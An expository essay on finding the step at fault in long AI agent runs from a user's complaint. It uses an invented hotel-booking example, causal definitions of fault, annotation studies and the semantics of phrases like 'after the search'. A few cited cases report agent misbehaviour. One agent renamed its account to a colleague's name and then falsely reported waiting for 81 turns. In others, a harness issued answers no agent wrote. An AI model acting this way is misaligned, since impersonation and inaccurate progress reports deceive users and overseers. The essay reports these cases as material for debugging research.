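# Locating the step at fault in a long agent run from a person's complaint

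## Agent trajectories, complaints, and the problem of matching them

Locating the step at fault means finding the step or steps in the record of an AI agent's work that made the result wrong. Often the only lead is a complaint, a person's remark in ordinary language that something went wrong, such as "it went wrong after the search". Grounding means matching such a remark to particular steps. Developers need grounding to repair agents, and anyone training an agent on what its users say needs it too.

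Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or calling an outside service. An agent combines a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with ordinary software called the harness. The harness gives the model its instructions and the history so far, carries out the tool calls the model writes, and returns the results.

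The work goes round in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and then an action, usually a call to a tool. The tool returns an observation, perhaps a web page or an error message, and the model continues from there until it writes a final answer. The trajectory is the full ordered record of one such run. *Self-Credit* (2026), a paper on training agents, divides it into turns of thinking, action and observation. In symbols, a run of $n$ turns is

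$$z_1, a_1, o_1,\; z_2, a_2, o_2,\; \dots,\; z_n, a_n$$

where $z_t$ is the model's thinking at turn $t$, $a_t$ its action and $o_t$ the observation that comes back. The last turn has no observation because its action is the answer. A step is one numbered unit of this record, usually one action with the observation that follows it.

Observations matter as much as actions for finding mistakes. A reader can check an agent's note about a web page only if the record includes the page. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of web-search agents, therefore stores search results, page contents and failed tool calls in order. The record still leaves out any part of the environment that the agent did not observe. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of training methods, that an agent that queries a database sees the result of the query, not the database itself.

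In everyday use, most runs are short. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Each user message led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes to over a hundred. In Anthropic's earlier measurements, the median stretch of work between a human message and the agent's next stop lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

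Agents on hard technical tasks run much longer. In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent that averaged 426 steps, 648 tool calls and about three and a half hours per task on FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very difficult programming problems. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a median of 2,347 steps for their own benchmark of 20 software projects. By their token counts, the model wrote about 148,000 tokens (word fragments) per run, roughly the length of a novel, not counting tool output.

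These step counts are hard to compare. For Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Desai and colleagues list a median of 824 steps. The *Marathoner* agent averages 105 on version 2.0 of the same benchmark, and *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which draws on 2,518 trajectories from many agents, gives an average of 33. Some of the spread comes from differences between agents, and much of the rest probably comes from different rules for dividing a run into steps, so a step number means little without the rule behind it.

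### A booking that goes wrong

Grounding is already hard in a run of twelve steps. In an invented example, the user asks for a refundable hotel in Lyon from 14 to 16 May for under 150 euros.

1. The agent reads the request.
2. It writes a plan, with the dates as March.
3. It searches for hotels.
4. It reads the results.
5. It opens Hotel A's page.
6. It notes the price, 140 euros.
7. It records free cancellation, though the rate on the page is non-refundable.
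8. It searches for reviews.
9. It chooses Hotel A.
10. It fills in the form.
11. It pays.
12. It reports the booking.

The user says: "It went wrong after the search."

The user could mean either of two searches. If they mean the search for hotels at step 3, any of steps 4 to 12 could be at fault; if they mean the search for reviews at step 8, only steps 9 to 12 could be. The steps that remain possible once someone has interpreted a complaint are its candidate set. The interpretation matters here because the false note about cancellation, at step 7, is in the larger set but not the smaller one. The smaller set contains only the choice, the form, the payment and the report, all of which follow sensibly from what the agent had written down by then.

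There are also two errors, and neither caused the other. Correct only step 7 and the user gets a refundable room in March. Correct only step 2 and the user gets the right nights with no right to cancel. A program that returns a single step for this complaint leaves half the failure unexplained, however well it chooses. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, allow for such cases in their study of 95 failed runs. For each run their annotator, the language model Claude, recorded one primary fault and could add a second, causally independent one. (Which step deserves the name "fault" when several qualify is a dispute of its own.)

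Finally, the wrong month comes before both searches, so "after the search", read literally, cannot refer to it. But its effects appear later. The search at step 3 uses March dates, and the 140 euros at step 6 is presumably a March price, so even the budget check, done correctly, concerned the wrong nights. The user may not see the word "March" until the report at step 12, so someone who says the run went wrong after the search may be accurately describing where the error became visible.

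Long gaps between fault and symptom are normal in the sample that Wang and colleagues studied. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from fault to symptom was 67% of the run. Part of that distance results from the definitions, since the protocol uses the earliest fault that leads to the failure and places the symptom at the final output or the end of the run. In one run the paper describes, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A user who complained that "it just sat there waiting" would be describing those 81 turns correctly, but the fault occurred before them.

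Sometimes no step contains the mistake. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, an agent planning a birthday weekend in New York spent 140 of its 200 steps comparing hotel rates across every weekend in May. It never opened the event pages it needed for prices and venues, and it ran out of steps before writing the trip summary. One can say roughly when the agent should have moved on, but there is no recorded action to correct.

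Still, the record often shows that something is wrong. In 72% of the failed runs, Wang and colleagues found an observation or message that came before the failure and contradicted the agent's error, just as Hotel A's page contradicts the note at step 7. In most of those runs, no agent acted on it. A careful reader could therefore often find *a* fault without any complaint. The complaint adds a hint about which part of the run to read and some evidence about which fault the person minds.

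### Training from one verdict

Work on this problem constantly uses four terms from reinforcement learning, the training of a model by trial and reward. The policy is the model regarded as a rule for acting. Given the history so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next output, and training shifts those probabilities. The reward is the number that training is meant to raise. For agents it is usually 1 if the finished task passes a check and 0 if it doesn't. The advantage measures how much better a run or an action turned out than expected. Credit assignment means deciding how much each step contributed to the outcome, so that training can change the right steps.

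A common method called GRPO shows why credit assignment is a problem. The agent attempts the same task $G$ times, and the advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i = R(\tau_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R(\tau_j)$$

where $\tau_i$ is the trajectory of attempt $i$. Suppose an agent tries the Lyon booking eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25, so every failed attempt has an advantage of −0.25, and GRPO applies that one number to every token the model wrote in the attempt. In the run above, training pushes against the March dates and against the false note about cancellation. It pushes with the same weight against the correct reading of the price.

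Zhang's survey describes the general problem, which is that a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. The survey estimates that over 100 turns the signal for each action is about 100 times worse than in a single-turn problem, but later says that this figure doesn't hold generally, because the noise depends on the policy, the baseline and the kind of trajectory as well as on length. Even without this estimate, a pass-or-fail verdict is not enough to identify the step at fault, because it carries at most one bit of information and singling out one step among 426 takes almost nine. The information that separates good steps from bad has to come from another source, such as a score for each step or a comparison across many runs.

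Comparing runs does work. If attempts with March dates always fail and attempts with May dates sometimes succeed, penalties accumulate on the March dates, while rewards and penalties roughly balance for correct price readings, which occur in both good and bad attempts. Zhang and colleagues trained their *Marathoner* agent with eight attempts per task and a 0-or-1 reward from software tests, plus a bonus of 0.5 for the whole run when a judging model found especially valuable work in its second half. The agent's score on FrontierSWE rose from 10.2 to 26.4, though some of that gain must come from an earlier stage in which the model imitated about 41,000 successful runs by a stronger one.

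A user books the Lyon hotel only once, so there is one trajectory and one sentence of complaint, with no other attempts to compare. Locating the step at fault is therefore much more useful here than in a training laboratory that can run the task again.

### Repairing the run and training the model

People want the location of a faulty step for two purposes, and a wrong location costs something different in each.

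One purpose is to repair the run or the system that produced it. The user wants the right booking, and the developer wants to find the prompt, tool or missing check that let the error through. The natural way to repair the booking is to return the agent to its state just before the fault and let it continue. If someone places the fault at step 9, the agent restarts with both errors still in its notes, chooses Hotel A again and may pay a second time. Wang and colleagues warn that agents in current rollback systems can repeat actions they have already committed, including payments. By their count, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would follow again.

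Placing the fault too early does less harm than placing it too late. A restart from step 1 repeats a few harmless lookups and gives the agent another chance at the dates and the cancellation terms, though it may get them wrong again. Restarting from either point doesn't recover the money from step 11, which only the hotel can refund. A developer given the wrong location spends hours in the wrong part of the system or fixes something that wasn't broken. These mistakes tend to be noticed, because the failure comes back and somebody looks again. A developer can also work with a short list of candidate steps, since reading steps 4 to 7 takes a minute.

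In training, the step a system blames determines how the agent's policy changes. If the system wrongly blames step 8, the agent becomes slightly less likely to look up reviews before booking, in every later run and for every user, and it keeps misreading cancellation terms. There is no failed repair to show that the system blamed the wrong step.

Related work provides some evidence that bad feedback harms training. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on users' replies and distinguishes the verdict in a reply from any correction in it. "You should have checked the file first" contains both, while "It went wrong after the search" contains a verdict and a rough location but no correction. The system uses a judging model to check whether a reply contains a meaningful correction before extracting one, because forced extraction produces poor hints that destabilise training.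 This finding concerns the content of hints, not their position, but a good correction attached to the wrong step is also a poor hint.

Training can tolerate some location errors that repair can't, because it draws on many complaints. If the errors are random, the undeserved penalties fall on different good steps each time, and much of the damage averages out. A system that is unsure can also spread a small penalty over the whole candidate set, though this moves back towards giving every step the same score. Neither averaging nor spreading the penalty helps when the errors are biased in the same direction, for instance because people tend to blame whatever came just before the bad result. An agent trained on such blame would become less likely to fill in forms and pay for rooms, but about as likely as before to write down the wrong month.

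## What counts as the step at fault

In the Lyon booking, four steps could each be called the step at fault. Step 2 contains the earliest mistake, the wrong month. Step 7 contains the false note about cancellation. The payment at step 11 made both mistakes expensive, and the user found out from the report at step 12. Researchers have different names for these, and a program that returns "the faulty step" can be right by one definition and wrong by another.

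The step at fault is simplest to define as the first error, the earliest step that contains a mistake. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) define this more carefully for written solutions to physics problems, as the first numbered step that contains a false claim about the question, the physics or mathematics, or what the solution has already argued. Trying an approach and dropping it isn't an error, though a false claim made along the way is. They chose this label so that annotators wouldn't also have to judge which step did most to produce the final answer, which is a less reliable judgement.

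In a long agent run, the first error may have nothing to do with the failure. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs of coding agents on Terminal-Bench, using labels that a language model drafted and people checked and finalised. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one recovered error, which is a mistake that the agent later corrects or replaces. Failed runs also contain recovered errors, and a search for the first error will often stop at one.

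### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, wanted a definition that leaves out harmless mistakes. They needed it for Who&When, their collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, in which experts marked the agent and the step responsible. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake that agent $i$ made at step $t$ and replace it with a correct action. The steps before $t$ stay as they were, and the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Call the new run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is a decisive error if the original run failed and the new run succeeds, which is the only case where this product equals 1:

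$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = Z(\tau)\,\big(1 - Z(\tau^{(i,t)})\big)$$

Several mistakes may pass this test, so the decisive step is the earliest of them:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\,:\,\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1} t$$

Whether a step is decisive depends heavily on how the later actions change once it is corrected. If they change only as much as the correction requires, correcting step 2 or step 7 alone leaves the other error in place and the booking still fails. No step is then decisive, even though the run contains two clear mistakes.

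Zhang and colleagues can't have meant "to ensure correctness" literally, because the decisive step would then always be the first error, and they say that not every mistake leads to failure. On a literal reading, once step 2 is right, every later action is right too, including the note at step 7. The booking then succeeds, so step 2 is decisive. By the same reasoning, correcting the first mistake in any run would lead to success if the task was possible, even if the agent had repaired that mistake itself two steps later. In practice, their annotators had to pick the most severe of several mistakes, which they describe as sometimes subjective.

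*DeFA* (2026), a method for finding decisive steps, adds the sensible condition that a correct alternative must have been feasible at that step. An agent that couldn't have known better at step $t$ may still have caused the failure there, but it had nothing to correct.

### Letting the agent run again

One could also correct a single step and let the real agent continue from there, and it might not repeat its second error. If it reads cancellation terms correctly half the time, about half the re-runs from a corrected step 2 will succeed. The result of a single re-run would then be down to chance, and even with many re-runs, whether step 2 counts as decisive depends on the success rate required.

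In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) treats the outcome as a probability. The method keeps the steps before step $k$, then repeatedly has the agent decide step $k$ afresh and continue to the end. The effect of an early step is hard to isolate because the agent also decides every later step afresh. Suppose the Lyon agent writes the right month nine times in ten, reads the terms correctly half the time, and never notices either mistake. Restarting at step 2 succeeds in $0.9 \times 0.5 = 45\%$ of runs. Restarting at step 1 also succeeds in 45% of runs because the agent then writes a new plan, even though nothing was wrong with step 1.

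Shah therefore looks for the *latest* step at which making the decision again still makes a statistically clear difference, and calls it the point of commitment. In the booking example this is step 2, because from step 3 onwards the plan is for March and no re-run succeeds. The rule rightly excludes step 1, but it also excludes step 7, where the agent misread the terms, because reading them correctly would not change the month back to May.

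Any such experiment has to start from the situation the agent was actually in. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) complain that researchers often define a fault by what would have happened after a correction, then have a person or a model guess that outcome from the transcript. Experts also assigned the Who&When labels by reading, so each label is a prediction that nobody tested by running the correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to restore a saved state, change only the part of the history they hold responsible, continue the run, and measure how faithfully the restored state reproduces the original.

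Their own test suggests the measurement is worth making. They continued a fixed program, with no language model involved, from 24 saved states in a setting where tools fail at random. Restored copies of a state always matched each other, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the random number generator's position, and restoring it made all 24 match the original run. None of these departures changed the final grade, so the practical damage may be small.

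A mismatch between the agent's notes and the world is probably a bigger worry. If someone corrects the false note from step 7 only after the payment at step 11, the agent has already paid for a room it would never have bought with accurate notes. A re-run can show what the false note changed only if it starts before the agent acts on that note.

### When either error is enough

The booking has no decisive step, which is an example of an old puzzle about causation. The but-for test says that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, call this the naive definition and show where it fails. If Mr B wins an election 6–5, each of his voters passes the test, because any one of them could have changed the result. If he wins 11–0, none of them passes, and his victory seems to have no cause. Similarly, suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks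 at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, so by the but-for test her throw wasn't a cause.

Their remedy builds on a definition of causation by Halpern and Judea Pearl, in which one may first change other facts and then ask whether the outcome depends on A. (Further conditions keep out false causes, such as Billy's throw, which never hit the bottle.) The degree of responsibility of A for the outcome is

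$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed to make A critical. It is 0 if A is not a cause at all. In the 6–5 election $k$ is 0 and each winning voter has degree 1. In the 11–0 election five others must switch sides before one vote matters, so each voter has degree 1/6. Suzy has degree 1/2 and Billy 0.

For the booking, let $M=1$ if the plan has the wrong month, $C=1$ if the note about cancellation is false, and $F=1$ if the booking fails. Either error is enough, so

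$$F = \max(M, C)$$

In the actual run $M=C=1$. Setting $M$ to 0 leaves $F=\max(0,1)=1$, so the wrong month is not critical. If $C$ is first set to 0, then $F=M$ and the month decides the outcome. This takes one other change, so $k=1$ and the wrong month has degree $1/(1+1)=1/2$. By symmetry, the false note also has degree 1/2. The correctly recorded price has degree 0.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the approach with a related legal test, Richard Wright's NESS test. Something passes this test if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result, as both errors were.

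The two halves are not shares of the blame, because degrees of responsibility needn't add up to one. Eleven voters with 1/6 each, for example, total almost two. Shah computes shares using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each step adds over all combinations of the others. In a test where failure required two errors together, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45. The rule also works when either error alone is enough to cause failure. With the invented probabilities above, the two errors raise the chance of failure from 55% to 100%, and each gets half of the increase, 0.225.

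*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points to a weakness in the $1/(k+1)$ measure, which doesn't reflect how many different rescues a cause belongs to. Suppose the Lyon agent could also have discovered that the note was false by reopening the hotel's page before choosing at step 9. Then a rescue requires a correct step 2 and either a correct step 7 or a different step 9. All three steps have degree 1/2, although only step 2 is part of every rescue. A bigger problem for finding faults is that step 9 scores as high as step 7, even though choosing Hotel A was reasonable given the note.

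Chockler and Halpern account for what an agent knew with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the agent's expected responsibility given what it knew before it acted. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which, the marksman holding it has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has blame 1/10. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its annotation instructions, separating the step where an error starts from the first step where the agent commits to it despite visible contrary evidence. An agent that copies a wrong price from a faulty web page introduces an error it has no way of knowing about. The Lyon agent could have known, since "May" was in the request and "non-refundable" was on the page.

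### Roles that depend on the complaint

The definitions so far concern the failure of the whole run, but a user usually complains about one specific problem. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a method for tracing complaints to their causes, therefore labels each step by its relation to the complaint. The table applies its seven labels to the booking, where the user complains, "I can't cancel this room".

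| Role | Meaning | In the booking |
|---|---|---|
| Error origin | First introduces the error behind the complaint | Step 7, the false note |
| Error propagation | Inherits the error and passes it on | Step 9, choosing Hotel A |
| Error manifestation | Exposes the result the user complains about | Step 12, if the report shows the rate |
| Recovered error | Introduced an error that the agent corrected or replaced before the complaint | None |
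| Supporting context | Provides relevant information without adding to the error | Step 5, the page with the true terms |
| Irrelevant | Has no direct relation to the complaint | Step 2, the wrong month |
| Missing action | Something necessary that the agent failed to do | Checking the terms before payment |

If the user says "You booked March" instead, step 2 becomes the origin, the search at step 3 carries the error forward, and step 7 is irrelevant. A specific complaint also makes the but-for test usable again. When the outcome in question is a room the user can't cancel, correcting step 7 alone prevents it, and the false note has degree 1. The complaint "It went wrong after the search" doesn't identify either error, so the tie remains.

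The same error can sometimes be described as either an origin or a missing action. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, an agent says at step 5 that it needn't inspect the configuration and assumes a parameter is 40. It reuses the number at step 12 and presents a wrong result at step 20, and the user objects that the configuration says 42. Jiang and colleagues label step 5 as the origin, but one could equally say that the agent failed to open the configuration. The choice affects what a program can return, because a missing action has no step number. The program can at best identify the gap between steps where the action belonged.

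In the booking, a good candidate for the step at fault is a missing check between steps 10 and 11. If the agent had compared the completed form and the hotel's terms with the user's request before paying, it would have caught both errors. Correcting any one recorded step would not have fixed the booking, but adding this check could have. However, an extra check would have prevented almost any failure, so an annotator could blame a missing action every time unless the user's instructions or the agent's own rules specify which checks were necessary.

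### The earliest fault or the last chance

Even when a run contains only one error, the step at fault could mean either the step where the error first occurred or the last step at which the agent could still have recovered from it.

Anyone who wants to rewrite a run or train on it has good reason to prefer the earliest fault. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) have a strong model read a small web agent's failed runs, find the earliest step that put each run on the path to failure, and rewrite everything from that step on. Correcting only the wrong click would leave in place the faulty reasoning and the notes that the agent relies on at every later step. If the strong model placed the fault too late, the part of the run it keeps would still contain the wrong belief.

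The argument for choosing the last chance is that it helps prevent damage. The Lyon agent could have undone either error at no cost until step 11, so a developer who can add only one safeguard should put it just before the payment, wherever the errors came from. The payment is a poor target for training, though, because the agent paid correctly for the room it had chosen.

Zhao and colleagues avoid the choice by marking three points in each failed run. The decisive error, which they identify in hindsight as the one that determined the failure, came at a median of step 7. Lock-in, after which they saw no successful recovery, came around step 12, and the first visible sign around step 16. Although the medians for decisive error and lock-in are about five steps apart, the median gap between the two was only one step. Still, 239 of the 1,184 failed runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

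Lock-in of this kind describes what the agent did, and Zhao and colleagues say they don't know that recovery was impossible. In one of their examples, an agent tried to enter a code repository at step 2, failed without an error message, and built a whole website in the wrong directory. They place lock-in at step 6. The agent got its first error message at step 23, when a person could presumably still have moved the files.

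*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a very different result from a stricter test of 596 failed runs, most likely on customer-service tasks in airline and retail settings. After each step, a program checks whether making the remaining correct changes could still bring the environment to its target state. A run has a decisive step, in this sense, if that was possible before the step but not after it. Only 66 of the 596 runs had one (36.4% of the airline failures and 2.3% of the retail failures). In the other 530, the task was apparently still achievable when the agent stopped, so the final fault was its failure to make the remaining changes before ending the run.

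Some instructions mix the two approaches. *OpenClawBench* (2026) has a guideline for annotators to label the earliest recoverable step at which intervening could plausibly have prevented the trouble. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a model to prefer the earliest source of bad data, but to break ties in favour of the first point that blocked recovery. Accuracy figures are hard to compare across datasets with such different rules, even when the label is called a root cause in all of them.

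### Labelling 95 failures again

A study by Wang and colleagues of 95 failed runs gives some idea of how often the choice of definition changes which step counts as at fault. Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When and already had human labels for the decisive step. The new annotation marked the origin, the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure.

A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and filled in 38 fields, following a written protocol of about four pages. It had to cite a specific place in the record for every step it named, and it didn't use the human labels. An earlier pilot on 20 runs had revealed 14 points where the vocabulary didn't fit, and the researchers revised the protocol before continuing. The study's main weakness is that it has no figure for agreement with human annotators using the same protocol.

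The origin was earlier than the human-labelled step in 37 of the 88 runs, by a median of three steps. It was the same step in 40 runs and a later one in 11. When it was earlier, the wrong assumption was usually already in the plan or a list of facts, and the human-labelled step acted on it. These earlier origins don't mean the human labels were wrong, because the two labels are defined differently and looking for the earliest fault naturally leads to earlier steps. The 11 later origins are real disagreements. The researchers checked them by hand and found that in most cases the human label marked a real error that the agents later repaired, which suggests that repaired errors can mislead careful experts.

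The definition seems to matter more in long runs. The two labels fell within one step of each other in 45% of long runs, compared with 66% of short ones. The two-error problem is also common, as Wang and colleagues recorded a second, causally independent fault that contributed to the failure in 34 of the 95 runs.

In eight of those 34 the second fault lay in the harness. A text search of all of Who&When found 25 runs in which the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of them, the human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinating one. Those agents may have made mistakes too, but a label that must name an agent and a step cannot record a fault in the harness.

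### Tracing back from the failing output

Annotators still need a procedure for getting from a visible failure to its origin. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTracer*, describe one for failed coding runs:

1. Start from the failing test output and find the preceding step whose action or output produced the error.
2. Ask which earlier decision led to that step going wrong.
3. Repeat until the preceding steps contain no error, or until the cause has nothing to do with the agent's earlier decisions.

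The chain ends at the "error-critical step", the earliest decision that set off the rest. Annotators had the task description, a reference solution and access to the environment. They also studied many agents' attempts at the same task, which made it easier to see where one departed from a sound approach. They marked partly correct code changes as incorrect and noted the ambiguity. If a step failed because of a network timeout or a missing package, they blamed the agent only if it could have avoided the problem, which they checked in the environment.

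In the booking run, an annotator who starts from the non-refundable room traces it back through the payment, the form and the choice of hotel to the note at step 7. The annotator stops there because the page at step 5 was accurate. An annotator who starts from the March dates traces them back through the form and the first search to the plan at step 2. Neither annotator has to judge the search for reviews, because it isn't on either path.

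The procedure traces a symptom back to its origin, so it can't locate an error whose symptom nobody has noticed. A failing test provides the symptom for a coding agent, but the annotator has to get the Lyon user's symptom from the complaint, and "It went wrong after the search" doesn't include one. Before tracing anything, the annotator has to work out whether the user is upset about the dates, the cancellation terms or both.

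## What a complaint says about where the error is

The complaint "It went wrong after the search" has three parts: an event ("it went wrong"), a reference point ("the search") and a relation between the two ("after"). Each part can be read in several ways, and different readings give different sets of candidate steps.

### Which search, and how soon after

"The search" is a definite description, a phrase that works only if the listener can tell which thing the speaker means. In the Lyon run, it could refer to either step 3 or step 8, and the user may not know there were two searches.

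For "after", it helps to use the relations between time intervals that James Allen set out in 1983. Interval X can precede Y with a gap between them, meet Y (end exactly where Y begins), overlap Y, start Y, finish Y, or lie inside Y. Each of these six has an inverse, and with equality that makes 13. "After" in the ordinary sense covers two of the 13: the search precedes the error, or the search meets the error. A speaker who means "immediately after" intends only the second. If each step is an interval that begins where the previous one ends, the candidate sets are:

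| "The search" | "After" means any later time | "After" means immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels, step 3 | Steps 4 to 12 | Step 4 |
| Reviews, step 8 | Steps 9 to 12 | Step 9 |

Only one of the four sets contains the false note at step 7, and none contains the wrong month, since step 2 meets the first search and comes before the second. The readings that single out one step do worst here. They pick step 4, where the agent reads the results, and step 9, where it chooses a hotel, and it did both sensibly given its notes.

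Even a correct phrase about when the error happened gives little information about which step caused it. If all 12 steps of a run are equally likely to be at fault before the complaint is read, narrowing them to nine gives $\log_2(12/9) \approx 0.4$ bits, and narrowing them to four gives about 1.6. In a run of 426 steps, a complaint that rules out the first half gives one of the nearly nine bits needed to identify the step, and leaves 213 steps to read.

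Where the search ends also matters. The log marks only steps 3 and 8 as searches, but a user may think of the search as a phase. If the phase runs from step 3 to step 6, when the agent found Hotel A and noted its price, the step right after it is step 7, the false note. If it runs from step 3 to step 8, the false note falls inside the search and the complaint excludes it.

Saying "after the search" also suggests that everything was fine until then, since someone who thought otherwise could have said "from the start". A training system might therefore count steps 1 to 3 as approved, which in the booking would reward the agent for writing down the wrong month.

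### "When" is looser than "after"

The user might just as easily have said "it went wrong when it searched for hotels". Moens and Steedman (1988), in *Temporal Ontology and Temporal Reference*, argue that "when" isn't primarily about time. One of their examples is a sentence that begins with when people built a bridge and has three possible endings: an architect drew up the plans, the builders used the best materials, or the city solved most of its traffic problems. The first happened before the building work, the second during it and the third afterwards, but "when" works with all three.

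Their explanation is that people remember an event together with what led up to it and what followed from it. They call this structure a nucleus, made up of a preparatory process, a culmination and a consequent state. "When" ties something to the nucleus through contingency, their term for a broad kind of dependence that includes causing and enabling. This is why "When my car broke down, the sun set" sounds odd, while the same sentence with "just after" is fine.

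On this account, "when it searched for hotels" can refer to the preparation for the search, which includes the plan at step 2. A program that translates both "when" and "after" into "a step number above 3" would therefore throw away a correct answer.

### Where it began, where it showed, or when someone noticed

The verb is ambiguous too. Moens and Steedman distinguish culminations, which are momentary changes that leave the world in a new state, from states. "The dates *went* wrong after the search" describes a change, which is false of the Lyon run because the dates were wrong from step 2 onwards. "The dates *were* wrong after the search" is true because it describes only a state. In Allen's terms, the interval during which the dates were wrong contains the search. An annoyed person probably doesn't choose between the two verbs very carefully.

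If "went wrong" refers to the origin of the error, the sets in the table are correct. If it refers to the manifestation, the table lists the steps where the error may have become visible, and the origin could be that step or any earlier one. An error that showed at step 4 began in steps 1 to 4, which include the wrong month but not the false note, while an error that showed at step 9 began in steps 1 to 9, which include both. If the error showed at some unspecified time after either search, the complaint doesn't rule out any of the 12 steps as its origin.

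The user may also be reporting when they noticed the problem rather than when it occurred in the run. Someone who read only the final report, and remembers a search before it, can truthfully say that they noticed the problem after the search. They may also misremember when they noticed it.

The same phrase can set opposite limits on which step is at fault. If "after the search" describes where the error began, it gives the earliest step that could be at fault. If it describes when the error showed or when someone noticed it, it gives at best the latest. A program that picks the wrong reading discards the steps it should have kept, which is a good reason to give each reading a probability rather than commit to one.

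### The same phrases in video

Computer-vision researchers have worked on a similar problem, finding the moment in a video that a sentence describes. *Localizing Moments in Video with Temporal Language* (2018) introduced TEMPO, a dataset built around the words "before", "after", "then" and "while". For one part, the researchers took descriptions of adjacent moments from an existing collection and joined them with templates such as "X before Y". For the other, people described a segment in relation to a reference moment they were given.

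A follow-up, *Exploiting Temporal Relationships in Video Moment Localization with Natural Language* (2019), splits each sentence into a main event, a context event and a temporal signal, and got the best results on TEMPO at the time. In the Lyon complaint, "it went wrong" is the main event, "the search" is the context event and "after" is the signal.

Complaints resemble these video sentences mostly in grammar, though. The TEMPO templates join adjacent moments, so "after" in them always means the very next moment, whereas an agent's error may come dozens of steps after the event the user mentions. The main clause of a video sentence also describes something visible, so a system can look for it and use the time phrase to choose between similar moments, but "it went wrong" describes nothing a system could look for. The video annotators were describing footage they could see, while a user may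 have seen only the agent's final message. A complaint may also be about something that should have happened and didn't, which has no corresponding clip.

### Six kinds of complaint

Complaints give different kinds of information, and a time is only one of them. The table gives an invented example of each kind for the Lyon booking.

| Information | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Bare disapproval | "This is no good." | All 12 steps |
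| A time | "It went wrong after the search." | Steps 4 to 12 or 9 to 12, or step 4 or 9 alone |
| A topic | "There's a problem with the dates." | Steps 1, 2, 3, 10 and 12, which handle dates |
| Expected against actual value | "I asked for May and you booked March." | Step 2, where "March" first appears |
| An omitted action | "You never checked the terms before paying." | No step, but a gap before step 11 |
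| An instruction for next time | "Next time, ask me before you pay." | No step, but a rule that applies just before step 11 |

When a person expresses disapproval without explaining it, whoever reads the log has to find the error without help. *Wink* (2026), a paper on misbehaving coding agents, describes a programming tool with "Like" and "Dislike" buttons. The researchers had to review the disliked runs themselves to learn what had gone wrong. Some of the agents had been stuck repeating the same actions, which makes it hard to say which repetition is the fault.

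A complaint that gives both the expected and the actual value narrows down the possible faulty steps the most, because a program can search the record for the unwanted value and go to its first appearance. But that step may not be the one at fault, so the program has to find the first point where the record is inaccurate. For example, if the user says "I wanted free cancellation and this is non-refundable", the word "non-refundable" might first appear at step 5, on the hotel's own page, which is accurate. The error is at step 7, where the agent wrote the opposite.

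In this example, searching by topic works better than searching by time. It leaves five steps to check, including the one with the wrong month. Topics that come up more often narrow the search less. A complaint about one configuration setting might leave three steps out of 400, while a complaint about "the code" would leave nearly all of them.

A complaint that the agent failed to do something points to a fault that no recorded step contains, but the person is partly guessing about what happened. The Lyon agent did open the page with the terms, but then recorded them wrongly. A developer who takes "you never checked the terms" literally will add a step that opens the page again, and the agent may misread it again.

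An instruction for next time describes what the user wants from future runs and gives very little information about this one. Every step in this run may have been right, since a user might ask the agent to confirm before paying in future even if this booking was fine.

Many complaints combine several kinds of information, and the parts can conflict. For example, "After the search you switched to March" gives a time and a value. If the time refers to when the error was made, the error can only be in steps 4 to 12, but the value matches only step 2, so a program that requires both finds no step. This suggests that the user saw the March dates after the search and assumed they were new. In a conflict like this I would trust the value over the time, because the program can check the value against the record.

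### What users say in practice

The published counts of user feedback show how often people say what was wrong, but none shows how often they give a time or name a step.

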